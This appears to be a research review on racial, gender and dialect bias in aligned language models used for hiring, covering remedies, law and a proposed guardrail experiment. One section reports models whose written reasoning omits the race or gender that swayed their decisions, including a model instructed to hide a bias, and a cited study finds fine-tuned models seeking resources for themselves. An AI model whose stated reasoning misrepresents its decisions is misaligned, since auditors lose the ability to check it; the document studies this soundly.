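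The contrast between what the models say about race and how they treat dialect looks like substitution, since a model that avoids judging by race still judges by something correlated with it. But the contrast could also grow in the "no shift" case, where training makes the models' statements about race more positive and leaves their treatment of dialect unchanged. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, summarise Hofmann's results as showing that human feedback mostly failed to reduce dialect bias and sometimes made it worse.

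Alignment training could also worsen bias against a dialect without any rule about race. A separate reward model often scores the main model's answers during this training. According to work cited in *Dialect vs Demographics*, reward models frequently give lower scores to text in African American English, and their accuracy on it is about 4% lower on average. A model trained on those scores would learn to avoid the dialect directly, rather than as a proxy for race.

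Kondapally and colleagues disagree with Hofmann about the effect of explicit prompts. They had three aligned models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against African American English grew when a model saw both tweets in a pair together, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. This may be because their prompts named a dialect and Hofmann's named a race, so only Hofmann's would clearly trigger the models' training about racial stereotypes. The models also rated the content of the tweet instead of its author, so a low score for sophistication may partly reflect informal wording.

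Models treat other dialects similarly. Kondapally and colleagues describe work by Bui and colleagues in which models attached more negative traits to some German dialects than to standard German. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) found that, in judgements relevant to housing, all ten models tested used more negative adjectives for African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than for standard American English. Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. Abdullah and Orji attribute the bias to prestige as well as race. A model that marks down a letter in African American English might also be responding to assumptions about the writer's education. If so, removing its knowledge of race would only partly help.

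### Hiring decisions before and after alignment

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler gave models pairs of résumés and asked which candidate to hire. They generated the résumés from American labour-market data, randomly choosing skills, education and experience typical of each occupation. Every résumé stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability. Each of the 29 models judged 70,800 pairs, 400 for each of 177 occupations. The study includes ten comparisons between an aligned model and its base version.

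Wang, Shen and Thaler used a regression to separate the effect of each characteristic from the effect of qualifications. They report that alignment increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The table converts their estimates into the chance that a model would choose a member of each group over an otherwise identical candidate, and into the years of education that would have the same effect.

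| | Chance, base | Chance, aligned | Years of education, base | Years of education, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Woman, against a man** | 50.6% | 53.2% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| **Black candidate, against a white one** | 50.5% | 52.4% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| **Disabled candidate, against a non-disabled one** | 49.1% | 47.8% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

The large percentages describe growth from very small effects, because base models chose almost at random. Only part of that growth is specific to group membership, since alignment made the models respond much more to everything in the file. The weight on each qualification rose by 235% to 352%. Relative to those weights, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only a little, and the penalty on disabled candidates shrank. Even so, an aligned model is less likely than a base model to choose a disabled candidate, because the base model gives little weight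 to anything in the résumé.

All 20 aligned models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates, while the effect of disability varied between models. In the review of field experiments that Wang, Shen and Thaler use for comparison, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants got 41% fewer. Aligned models gave Black applicants 9% more positive responses and disabled applicants 6% fewer.

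Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for the reason in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family they tested with fully public training data. Among about 110,000 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, disability appeared nearly as often as race or gender. But examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race and 34% less common than for gender. They also changed one label at a time and measured how the model's activations shifted towards choosing or rejecting the candidate. In the final layer, alignment moved this measure in favour of women and Black candidates and against disabled ones.

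The data plausibly explain why disability differs, but nobody has tested this by retraining the model with more examples about disability. The safety examples also make up only about 5% of the data used at that stage.

### Candidates without work experience

Some of the simulated candidates had never worked, and their résumés left out the work section, which also described candidates' skills. The model therefore could not see these candidates' skills. Wang, Shen and Thaler compare the models' treatment of them to statistical discrimination. This result is the closest to ban-the-box in the research on aligned models, since the model sees the candidate's group but lacks a signal about the individual.

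They report that alignment added a penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates without experience, but the penalty is relative to each group's usual treatment. The table shows each group's chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical candidate, as implied by their regression, when both have experience and when neither does.

| | Base, experience | Base, none | Aligned, experience | Aligned, none |
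|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Woman** | 50.6% | 50.6% | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| **Black candidate** | 50.5% | 50.5% | 52.9% | 51.6% |
| **Disabled candidate** | 49.1% | 48.8% | 47.8% | 45.7% |

Women and Black candidates without experience had about half the advantage of those with experience, but still did better than under the base models. Only disabled candidates ended up with a larger disadvantage. When Wang, Shen and Thaler pooled all 20 aligned models instead of the matched pairs, the extra penalty for Black candidates was no longer statistically significant.

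The models need not have inferred anything bad from the missing skills. Aligned models gave all three groups more credit for the same general skills, and gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same experience. After the regression controlled for this extra credit, being a woman or being Black brought no significant advantage, while being disabled still brought a penalty. A candidate whose résumé shows no skills or experience cannot earn the extra credit. That alone would shrink the advantage of women and Black candidates and leave less to offset the penalty on disabled candidates.

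The comparison with ban-the-box is also loose because these candidates had no experience to hide, and a model could infer that from a résumé without a work section. Ban-the-box laws remove the same question for everyone, so an employer learns nothing from its absence. A closer test would be to delete the work section from every file, including those of experienced candidates, and check whether the effect of the group label changed. Even that would not show what happens to proxies when the group label itself is removed.

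### Reasoning that leaves out the attribute

Auditors can't reliably tell which cues a model used by reading its reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* showed early on that reordering the options in multiple-choice examples could influence a model's answers, and that its written reasoning could then misrepresent why it gave them. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning steps correlated only moderately (below 0.6) with bias in the answers.

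The omission that Karvonen and Marks found in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about hiring also occurred in three other models. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in these models' explanations, even where the models clearly favoured Black or female candidates. *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a LessWrong post about the same work, puts the number of responses at over 1,000. It adds that a model can reach a yes-or-no decision without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may be a justification produced afterwards. On a task that requires many written steps, the reasoning may be a better guide to how the model decided.

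To test their method of finding influences that a model's reasoning doesn't mention, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants with certain features and to hide this in its reasoning. The method detected 85% of these hidden biases. Among seven models given no such instruction, it found unmentioned effects of gender in hiring in five, and of Black-sounding names in five.

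Mentioning an attribute is not good evidence that the model used it, either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Its loan decisions described such features as irrelevant, while its university admissions decisions sometimes counted them in an applicant's favour. Arcuschin and colleagues found 30 unmentioned biases in the other models. Grok avoided the "unmentioned" label for ten of these only because it mentioned the feature, so an audit that looked only for hidden influences would have missed them.

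The method can also miss cases where a model's explanation cites a proxy instead of the group. If a model rejected a Morehouse graduate because of the college and cited "limited fit with the alumni network", a search for mentions of race would find nothing, even though the explanation alludes to the college. Training a model not to mention race could encourage explanations like this without changing the decision. Nobody has compared the explanations of base and aligned models closely enough to show whether it does.

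### Which cue and which group

The findings conflict less once the cue and the task are set side by side.

| | Cue | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sun and colleagues** | "Black" and "white" | Pair words | "White" |
| **Sun and colleagues** | Names | Pair words | Black names, slightly |
| **Bai and colleagues** | Names and stated race | Assign two people to two roles | Mostly white people |
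| **Kondapally and colleagues** | Dialect | Rate tweets | Standard English |
| **Karvonen and Marks** | Names and colleges | Decide on an interview | Black and female candidates |
| **Wang, Shen and Thaler** | Stated group | Choose whom to hire | Black, female and non-disabled candidates |

Aligned models tend to favour Black candidates in interview and hiring decisions when a name or label clearly identifies race. The bias reverses when the cue is an ambiguous word or a way of writing. Sun and colleagues' results with names are the best evidence that the cue matters, because the direction of the bias changed while the model and task stayed the same.

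Whether the group is stated explicitly does not fully explain the difference. Wang, Shen and Thaler stated disability as plainly as race, and aligned models still penalised it. Naming the dialect made the results worse in Kondapally and colleagues' study. Models may have learned to favour particular groups in particular settings, depending on what their training covered. Some commenters on the LessWrong post suggest that developers expected bias against women and Black people and overcorrected for it. Others suspect that the models are imitating how a large technology company would hire. The bias persisted when Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity language from Meta's description, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation.

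Much of the disagreement between Bai and colleagues and the hiring studies probably comes from the difference in tasks. A model that must make one person an executive and the other a secretary has to rank them, which invites stereotyping, whereas an interview decision seems like a case that anti-discrimination training would cover. The models' age may also matter, since Bai and colleagues ran their tests in early 2024, and Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names while most later models did not.

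None of these studies measured how much weight the same model gave to a college or neighbourhood before and after alignment, so they cannot show whether alignment causes models to substitute proxies for group membership. They do suggest that a substituted proxy would shift decisions in the same direction as the stated attribute. If an aligned model favours Black candidates when their files state their race, a model that substitutes would give more credit for attending Morehouse after an employer deletes that statement. An auditor who looked only for new penalties on Black-linked proxies would miss this effect.

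## Ignoring, redacting, erasing or openly using the attribute

An employer who wants to stop race from affecting a model's decisions can tell the model to ignore it, redact it from the file or, with access to the model's activations, erase it from them. The employer can also record race and use it to correct the results. In tests, telling the model to ignore race worked least well, and erasure worked on the one proxy researchers tested. Using race openly can fix errors that remain when it is hidden, but it raises the most legal problems.

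### Instructions to ignore race and gender

Christian and Mazor took 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and wrote a version of each for every combination of two genders and four races. They gave these 520 versions, plus 65 blinded versions that mentioned neither race nor gender, to GPT-4.1 and to Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. A "yes" was always good for the person.

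They measured the answers in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them to probabilities. Their measure is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", which equals the logarithm of the odds:

response = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln [Pr(yes) / Pr(no)]

A response of 0 means the model is undecided, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7. The table gives the average distance, in logits, between a model's answers to two versions of the same decision, one that states race and gender and one that is blinded.

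| | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **No instruction** | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| **Do not discriminate** | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| **Ignore race and gender** | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| **What would you have decided without knowing?** | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, even though most average differences between groups shrank. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men of every race, by 0.67 logits on average. When Christian and Mazor asked what it would have decided without knowing, it favoured women by 1.95.

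How much these distances change decisions depends on how likely the model already was to say "yes". A shift of 3.85 logits raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%, but raises a 99.8% chance only to just over 99.99%. Part of the extra distance also comes from a general drift towards "yes", which was strongest when the models had to imagine not knowing. A drift that helps everyone equally is an error but not discrimination. The scholarship case is more worrying because the instruction turned a preference for men into a larger one for women, though Christian and Mazor found such reversals in only some of the decisions.

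Karvonen and Marks found a different weakness in instructions against bias, which they included in all their hiring prompts. In short, simple prompts, the four open-weight models they tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points, but the gaps grew when the prompts also gave the employer's name, location and a description of its culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The gap also depended on which instruction they used, and it reached 15 points in some combinations of model, employer and instruction. An employer who tests an instruction on a simple prompt may therefore learn little about how it will work in practice.

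Names remained visible in these tests. The results show that instructions often fail to stop a model from using race, but not whether an instruction makes the model rely less on the name and more on the college.

### A copy that never saw the attribute

Christian and Mazor next showed each model a redacted version of the case in the same conversation and told it to consider only that version. Neither race nor gender then had a statistically significant average effect. But the answers were still far from the blinded ones, differing by 3.81 logits for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1. A model can therefore pass a test for average group differences and still decide individual cases quite differently from how it would have without seeing race or gender.

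Letting the model send the redacted case to a fresh copy of itself was the remedy that worked, but the models seldom used this option when it was left up to them. GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases when instructed to ignore race and gender, and in none when instructed not to discriminate. It never named the person's race or gender to the copy, but under the first instruction, a third of its requests still contained "he" or "she". Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of its requests.

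Christian and Mazor therefore themselves supplied correctly redacted cases and the copies' answers. Both models nearly always accepted the copy's answer. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. An employer who wants this result should build the redaction into the screening software rather than leave it to the model. This takes extra computation and slows the answer.

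The method also records when a model overrules the copy. In a separate test, the models had to take sides in a dispute between the user and someone else, and the copy was not told which party was the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't.

Redaction removes the effect of the stated attribute because the eight versions of each decision differ only in race and gender, and become the same text once those details are gone. But a Morehouse graduate's résumé still differs from an Emory graduate's after redaction, and models can often infer an applicant's group from what is left.

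Christian and Mazor did not vary any proxies, so their results do not show whether hiding race changes the weight a model gives to a college. They also judge success by how close a model's other answers come to its blinded answer. If the model relies more on the college when race is hidden, the blinded answer already substitutes college for race, and bringing other answers closer to it would spread that substitution.

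### Erasing race inside the model

Karvonen and Marks applied their race edit, which moves every activation to a neutral point between the averages for Black and white people, to the same four open-weight models. In realistic prompts, the racial gap usually fell below 1 percentage point and always fell below 2.5, including when the college was the only sign of race in the file.

The table shows how the edit changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

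| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small 24B** | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The full edit did little damage except in the smallest model. A simpler edit, which set the position along the race direction to zero instead of the neutral midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Where a model had initially shown no bias, the full edit changed its average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. But exam scores and acceptance rates do not measure whether the edited models choose better or worse employees, and Karvonen and Marks had no job performance data to test that.

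The college test is directly relevant to substitution because it measured the same proxy effect with and without a guardrail, and the guardrail reduced it. But the files never stated race, so the test doesn't show whether the models had relied more on the college because race was missing. Nor does it show how the guardrail affected the weight the models gave to other details, such as the applicant's address.

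Erasure may also work less well in other settings. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work in which erasing race from two smaller models roughly halved their bias but transferred poorly to prompts with a different format. An employer who can use a commercial model only through its developer's interface cannot edit its activations, so the developer would have to do the erasing.

### Keeping the knowledge and removing the stereotype

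A model sometimes needs to recognise a group, for example to translate a text about it. Sun and colleagues even favour strengthening a model's awareness of race. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tests whether researchers can remove stereotypes from Gemma 2 9B without impairing its ability to recognise groups.

They gave the model lists of eight words and asked it to attach a label to each. Labelling a name with a race or gender measured recognition, and labelling a job with one measured stereotyping. To score the stereotyping, they compared the share *P*(*c*) of jobs that got each label *c* with a reference share *R*(*c*):

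KL = Σ *P*(*c*) log [*P*(*c*) / *R*(*c*)]

For race, the reference gave each of four groups an equal share. A model that spread its labels evenly would score 0, and one that always chose the same race would score about 1.39, using natural logarithms.

Shan and Mueller used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into features, then switched some of them off. Removing the features that most affected how the model labelled names by race lowered racial stereotyping of jobs by 34.2% and accuracy on names by 2.1%. The equivalent change for gender lowered stereotyping by 6.1% and slightly improved recognition. The removed features responded mostly to formal and technical language rather than to explicit mentions of a group, which is some evidence that the model's stereotypes relied on indirect cues.

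The method was less reliable than those averages suggest. Racial skew fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters. Choosing features instead by how often they were active alongside a racial label lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and hardly reduced racial stereotyping. When the researchers removed the features that most affected how the model matched jobs with levels of education, its answers moved 75.5% further from American labour statistics, because it began to match almost every job with a bachelor's degree.

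These are word-labelling tasks, and an even spread of races across jobs is not the same as fair hiring. Still, an auditor who checks only the bias that an edit targets could miss a new bias elsewhere. In one case, an edit that reduced the education and gender errors raised racial bias by 3%.

### Reducing what a field reveals

Deleting a college or an address removes useful information along with the clue to race. *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, from November 2026, describes a way to keep the field but make it reveal less about race. Its author, Nirek Sharma, works for Upstart, a lending company that paid for the research and has applied for patents on the method.

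The method first tests whether any value of a field reveals a person's group. Averages can miss such values when few people have them. For example, few applicants list Morehouse, so the college is only weakly correlated with race, but someone who lists it is very likely Black. In one of Sharma's simulations, 1% of people had a certain value, and about 92% of those people belonged to a group that made up a fifth of the population. The correlation between the field and the group was only 0.19.

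Sharma instead looks for the value, or range of values, with the largest share of group members. The field counts as a proxy if that share reaches

*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

where *π* is the group's share of everyone and *B* is how many times the evidence must multiply the odds of membership. If *B* is 19, the threshold is about 83% for a group that makes up 20% of people and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. Using 95% for both groups would require far stronger evidence for the smaller one. Sharma leaves the choice of *B* to the company, which is a weakness in a test that companies would use to check themselves.

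If a field fails the test, a second model adjusts each person's value, using that person's other fields. It learns to make

(largest group share in any range)² + *λ* × (average squared adjustment)

as small as possible. A lower *λ* allows larger adjustments, which hide more. The second model needs group labels while it learns but not when it adjusts a new applicant's value.

Sharma tried this on Californian census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. People without a high school diploma disproportionately belonged to a census category called "some other race", which made up about 12% of the sample. The table shows the largest share that this group made up at any level of education, and how much the education field added to the income model's AUC compared with deleting it.

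| Version of the education field | Largest group share | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| **Random noise added** | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| **Small adjustment** | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| **Larger adjustment** | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| **Largest adjustment** | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| **Deleted** | 11.4% | 0 |

The larger adjustment hid most of the field's link to the group and kept about three-quarters of its predictive value. Random noise hid much less of the link and destroyed nearly all of the predictive value. All the gains were small, however, because the other fields already predicted income well.

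Sharma acknowledges that fields can each pass the test and still reveal the group when combined. This matters for substitution because a model refitted after one proxy is weakened can put more weight on the others. Sharma reports how much the adjusted field reveals about the group and how accurate the model remains, but not how the weights on the other fields change.

For language models, Sharma suggests screening the text for signs of group membership and rewriting the parts that reveal it, perhaps by converting dialect to standard English. Sharma does not test this. A rewriting model would have to preserve every job-relevant detail in a résumé, but some of those details, such as a language or a college, are themselves proxies for the group.

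### Correcting with the attribute in view

All these methods try to weaken the connection between group and decision, but they do not correct information that is already biased, such as low ratings from a prejudiced manager. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied how such errors combine with proxies. Before training models on seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images, they removed members of a disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, or varied how well the other fields predicted group membership.

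Leaving people out of the training data did less harm than researchers usually assume. Biased outcomes combined with strong proxies could do much more harm. A likely reason is that proxies let a model reproduce the bias without the group label. This could happen when an employer fine-tunes a model on its own past decisions.

A company also needs group data to detect a proxy reliably. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives the example of a bank that may not consider marital status. Its model predicts defaults from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they have. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, as in the test Prince and Schwarcz suggest, both fields stop predicting defaults. The bank could not have found this out without data on marital status.

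Fagan argues that the bank should drop any proxy it can remove without losing accuracy, but that the people suing it are best placed to find a less discriminatory model, as long as they can get the data for testing. Pope and Sydnor's correction would keep the proxies but give them only the weight they have when the model also includes marital status. Both approaches require someone to use marital status to build or check the model, but two applicants who differ only in marital status would get the same score.

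Setting a different threshold for each group goes further, because the applicant's group then affects the decision. The main objection is that someone may lose a job to a person with a lower score because of race. Supporters reply that equal scores do not always mean equal ability, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of biased recommendation letters. That reply depends on evidence that the scores are biased, and in which direction. Many aligned models already favour Black and female candidates in hiring tests, so a correction based on the history of human hiring could widen the gap.

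Christian and Mazor found that language models were poor at estimating their own bias. This is a reason for an employer not to tell a model the applicant's race and ask it to make a fair allowance for it. An employer can more easily check a correction calculated outside the model, from known outcomes, than one the model makes as it reads the application.

### The law in December 2026

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against employment discrimination, forbids disparate treatment, so an employer who gives applicants credit or penalties for their race runs a serious legal risk, whichever group benefits. Since 1991, the Act has also forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests. If a court counted a model's résumé score as such a test, separate cutoffs would be illegal even if they were meant to correct for bias.

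Deliberately replacing race with a proxy does not avoid the problem. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions and repeated an old principle that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Fagan interprets the law as still allowing universities to use neutral criteria that correlate with race, such as family income, if they do not choose those criteria in order to select by race. The case concerned universities, but employers face a similar question about motive.

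Lawyers disagree about the legality of using race solely to build or audit a model. According to Fagan's summary of the debate, Kim thinks some ways of removing bias from an algorithm are not discrimination at all, while Bent thinks race-aware methods need the same justification as affirmative action. Mayson warns that using race in a model may count as intentional discrimination. The dispute applies to Pope and Sydnor's method because it needs data on race to fit the model.

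A company that leaves race out of its screening model can still face a disparate-impact claim, but federal agencies have retreated from enforcing the disparate-impact rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But they rarely have the data to show which fields a model relied on.

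Some states regulate proxies directly. An Illinois law in effect since 1 January 2026 bars employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. The law also bars them from using "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes", according to Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024).

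The Illinois clause names zip codes but not colleges, languages or hobbies, which were much more revealing in the résumé tests. The ban on discriminatory effects could still cover those. People could also disagree about what counts as using a zip code "as a proxy". An employer who uses zip codes to estimate commuting time might say that this has nothing to do with race, and Datta and colleagues' hypothetical bank might say the same about lending only in suburbs.

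*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new Article 4a, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk AI systems "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Those categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not gender, which ordinary data protection rules cover. Systems that screen job applicants generally count as high-risk.

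According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider may use the sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The provider must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The permission covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models as well as the companies that build high-risk tools.

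Article 4a makes it easier to collect data on applicants' ethnic origin to run an audit or fit a correction like Pope and Sydnor's. It does not permit an employer to treat applicants differently because of their origin, which EU law on direct discrimination still governs. Its condition about synthetic data favours methods like Karvonen and Marks's edit, which they built entirely from invented texts. A company could apply such an edit without knowing any applicant's race, though it might still need real data to check that the edit worked on its own applicants.

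## An experiment that would isolate the effect of a guardrail

None of the studies so far has measured how much weight the same model gives a proxy with and without a guardrail, both when files state the applicant's race and when they omit it. Karvonen and Marks came closest when they measured the effect of a college before and after erasing race, but their files never stated race. In one respect, this experiment would be easier than Agan and Starr's. They could not choose which employers removed the box, but a researcher can give the same résumé to a model with a guardrail and to an otherwise identical copy without one.

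### Four things to vary

The researcher takes one model, adds a single guardrail to one copy, and writes several versions of each résumé.

| What varies | Versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Guardrail** | Off, on | A sentence telling the model to ignore race |
| **Attribute** | Black, white, not stated | A line giving the applicant's race |
| **Proxy** | Absent, present | Georgetown or Howard |
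| **Individual signal** | Shown, hidden | The score on a skills test |

This makes 24 combinations. The attribute needs a "not stated" version as well as two stated ones because models may infer it when it is missing. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found that Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 assumed users were white for nearly all prompts without any racial cue, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". For the first two models, deleting "white" from a file might therefore have much less effect than deleting "Black".

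Comparing the two copies on files that state race shows whether the instruction moves weight from race to the college. Files that omit race give the model no label to ignore, so if the instruction still changes the effect of the college, it has affected how the model handles the rest of the file, perhaps because the model also stops using a race it had inferred. Comparing files that state race with files that omit it, in the copy without the instruction, shows the effect of redaction. Researchers need all these comparisons because an instruction and redaction can have different effects, as Christian and Mazor found when their instructions moved models further from the answers the models gave when blinded.

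Showing the skills score in some files and hiding it in others tests the economists' explanation. If a model uses the college to infer something missing from the file, substitution should be smaller when the score is shown, because the score is direct evidence of skill.

### Substitution and the group gap

Substitution is the difference between the two copies' proxy effects, written *E*:

substitution = *E*(guardrail on) − *E*(guardrail off)

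When a proxy lowers an applicant's chances, the penalty is simpler to count as a positive number. Suppose half of all applicants belong to a group, and 75% of members and 25% of non-members live in a certain neighbourhood. Without the guardrail, the model lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 6 percentage points for being a member and by 4 for living in the neighbourhood. With the guardrail, it deducts nothing for membership and 7 points for the neighbourhood, so substitution is 3 points.

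The group gap also depends on how many people in each group have the proxy:

gap = attribute effect + (difference in how often the groups have the proxy) × proxy effect

guardrail off: 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 points

guardrail on: 0 + 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 points

The guardrail therefore causes substitution, but it also cuts the gap by more than half. The table shows who gains and who loses, with penalties measured relative to a non-member who lives elsewhere.

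| | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| **Member, in the neighbourhood** | 10 | 7 |
| **Member, elsewhere** | 6 | 0 |
| **Non-member, in the neighbourhood** | 4 | 7 |
| **Non-member, elsewhere** | 0 | 0 |

The experiment needs to report both the gap and substitution. A researcher who saw only the gap would miss the non-members who lose 3 points because of their address, and substitution alone might lead to the conclusion that the guardrail had hurt the group it was meant to protect.

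The 3 points are also what omitted-variable algebra would predict. Members make up 75% of applicants from the neighbourhood and 25% of applicants from elsewhere. A model that replaced the missing label with its best guess would add 6 × 0.5 = 3 points to the neighbourhood penalty. This gives a yardstick for real results:

share of full substitution = substitution / (lost attribute effect × difference in group share)

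Here the share is 1. If the neighbourhood penalty had risen by only 1 point, the share would be a third. A share above 1 would suggest that the model overestimates how much the neighbourhood reveals, or that the guardrail affects how the model treats addresses in some other way.

Percentage points can mislead when a guardrail changes how often the model answers "yes" overall. If a college adds 0.3 logits to an applicant's score, it raises a 50% chance of an interview to 57.4%, but a 90% chance only to 92.4%. A guardrail that made the model answer "yes" more often could therefore shrink the proxy effect from 7.4 points to 2.4 without changing the weight on the college. Christian and Mazor's instructions did push models towards "yes", so the researcher should report effects in both logits and percentage points, and choose résumés that get an interview about half the time. The researcher should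 choose the skills scores with the same care, because the proxy may barely change the chance of an interview for an applicant with an excellent score.

### How many résumés it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two average scores. Substitution compares four averages, for the proxy present and absent in each copy, and the formula becomes

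*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4*v*(1 − *ρ*) / *δ*²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *δ*. The term *v* is the variance of a single decision, and *ρ* is the correlation between the model's answers to different versions of the same file.

When about half of the decisions are "yes", *v* is 0.25. If every cell uses different résumés, *ρ* is 0 and the experiment needs about 8,700 decisions per cell, or 35,000 in all, to detect substitution of 3 points. If each résumé appears in all four cells and the answers correlate at 0.8, about 1,740 résumés are enough, or 7,000 decisions in all. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for this kind of calculation, but its formula is for a gap between two proportions. Without adjustment, it would give about 4,350 unpaired decisions per cell, half the necessary number.

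A correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same résumé can get a "yes" one time and a "no" the next. If the chance of an interview were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across résumés, the correlation between single answers to two versions would be at most one third, even if the change between versions had no effect. The experiment would then need about 5,800 résumés.

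Reading the probability of "yes" directly from the model avoids this problem. With the same even spread and a correlation of 0.8 between the probabilities, about 580 résumés would be enough. This method works only when the model answers without reasoning first and its developer gives access to the probabilities. Otherwise, the researcher can ask each question several times and average the answers.

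Miller advises against the alternative of setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. The model then always gives its more likely answer, so a college that raised an applicant's chance from 30% to 45% would seem to have no effect, and one that raised it from 49% to 51% would seem to determine the answer entirely. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, this also triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions cannot reduce. Zero is still the right setting if employers run the model at zero.

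Other choices raise the number of résumés needed. Testing whether the skills score reduces substitution by 3 points means comparing two estimates of substitution, which takes twice as many résumés, or about 3,490. With 20 planned comparisons, a standard correction for multiple testing raises the number needed from 1,740 to about 3,300. Résumés built from the same template or for the same job advertisement are not fully independent. Miller found that allowing for such clusters could make standard errors three times as large, and offsetting that would take nine times as many résumés.

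The sample size also limits what a null result can show. With 1,740 résumés and an estimate of zero, the 95% interval would run from about −2.1 to 2.1 points. The researcher should decide in advance how much substitution would matter, and report "no shift" only if the whole interval lies within that margin.

### Adding a guardrail and nothing else

A base model and its aligned version differ in far more than the guardrail. In the matched pairs that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested, alignment made the models respond more to every qualification, so an applicant's college could count for more after alignment simply because everything in the résumé did.

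The cleanest change is to add an instruction to the prompt. *RupeeBias* (2026) asked models to estimate salaries for people in India, with and without a request to be "fair and unbiased". The request usually reduced bias, but it increased GLM 5.1's bias in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The version without the instruction should get an irrelevant sentence of the same length, since any extra text might change the answers. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control to separate the effect of asking a model to reason from the effect of a longer prompt.

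The same precaution applies to the words that state race. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) tested five models by adding "Black", "White" or the unrelated word "standing" to a prompt. "Black" raised the models' average F1 score by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The racial words therefore had an effect beyond that of adding an extra word, at least in those models.

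To study a guardrail that comes from training, the researcher has to fine-tune both copies of the model. One learns from examples in which an assistant declines to use race, and the other from the same number of examples in the same style on a neutral subject. The second copy matters because training can change behaviour outside its subject. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared models trained on harmful medical advice with models trained on correct medical advice. The harmful advice made the models much more likely to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. An average over every kind of behaviour would have hidden this, because the change was concentrated in a few kinds. A researcher who averaged over colleges, addresses and hobbies could miss substitution in the same way.

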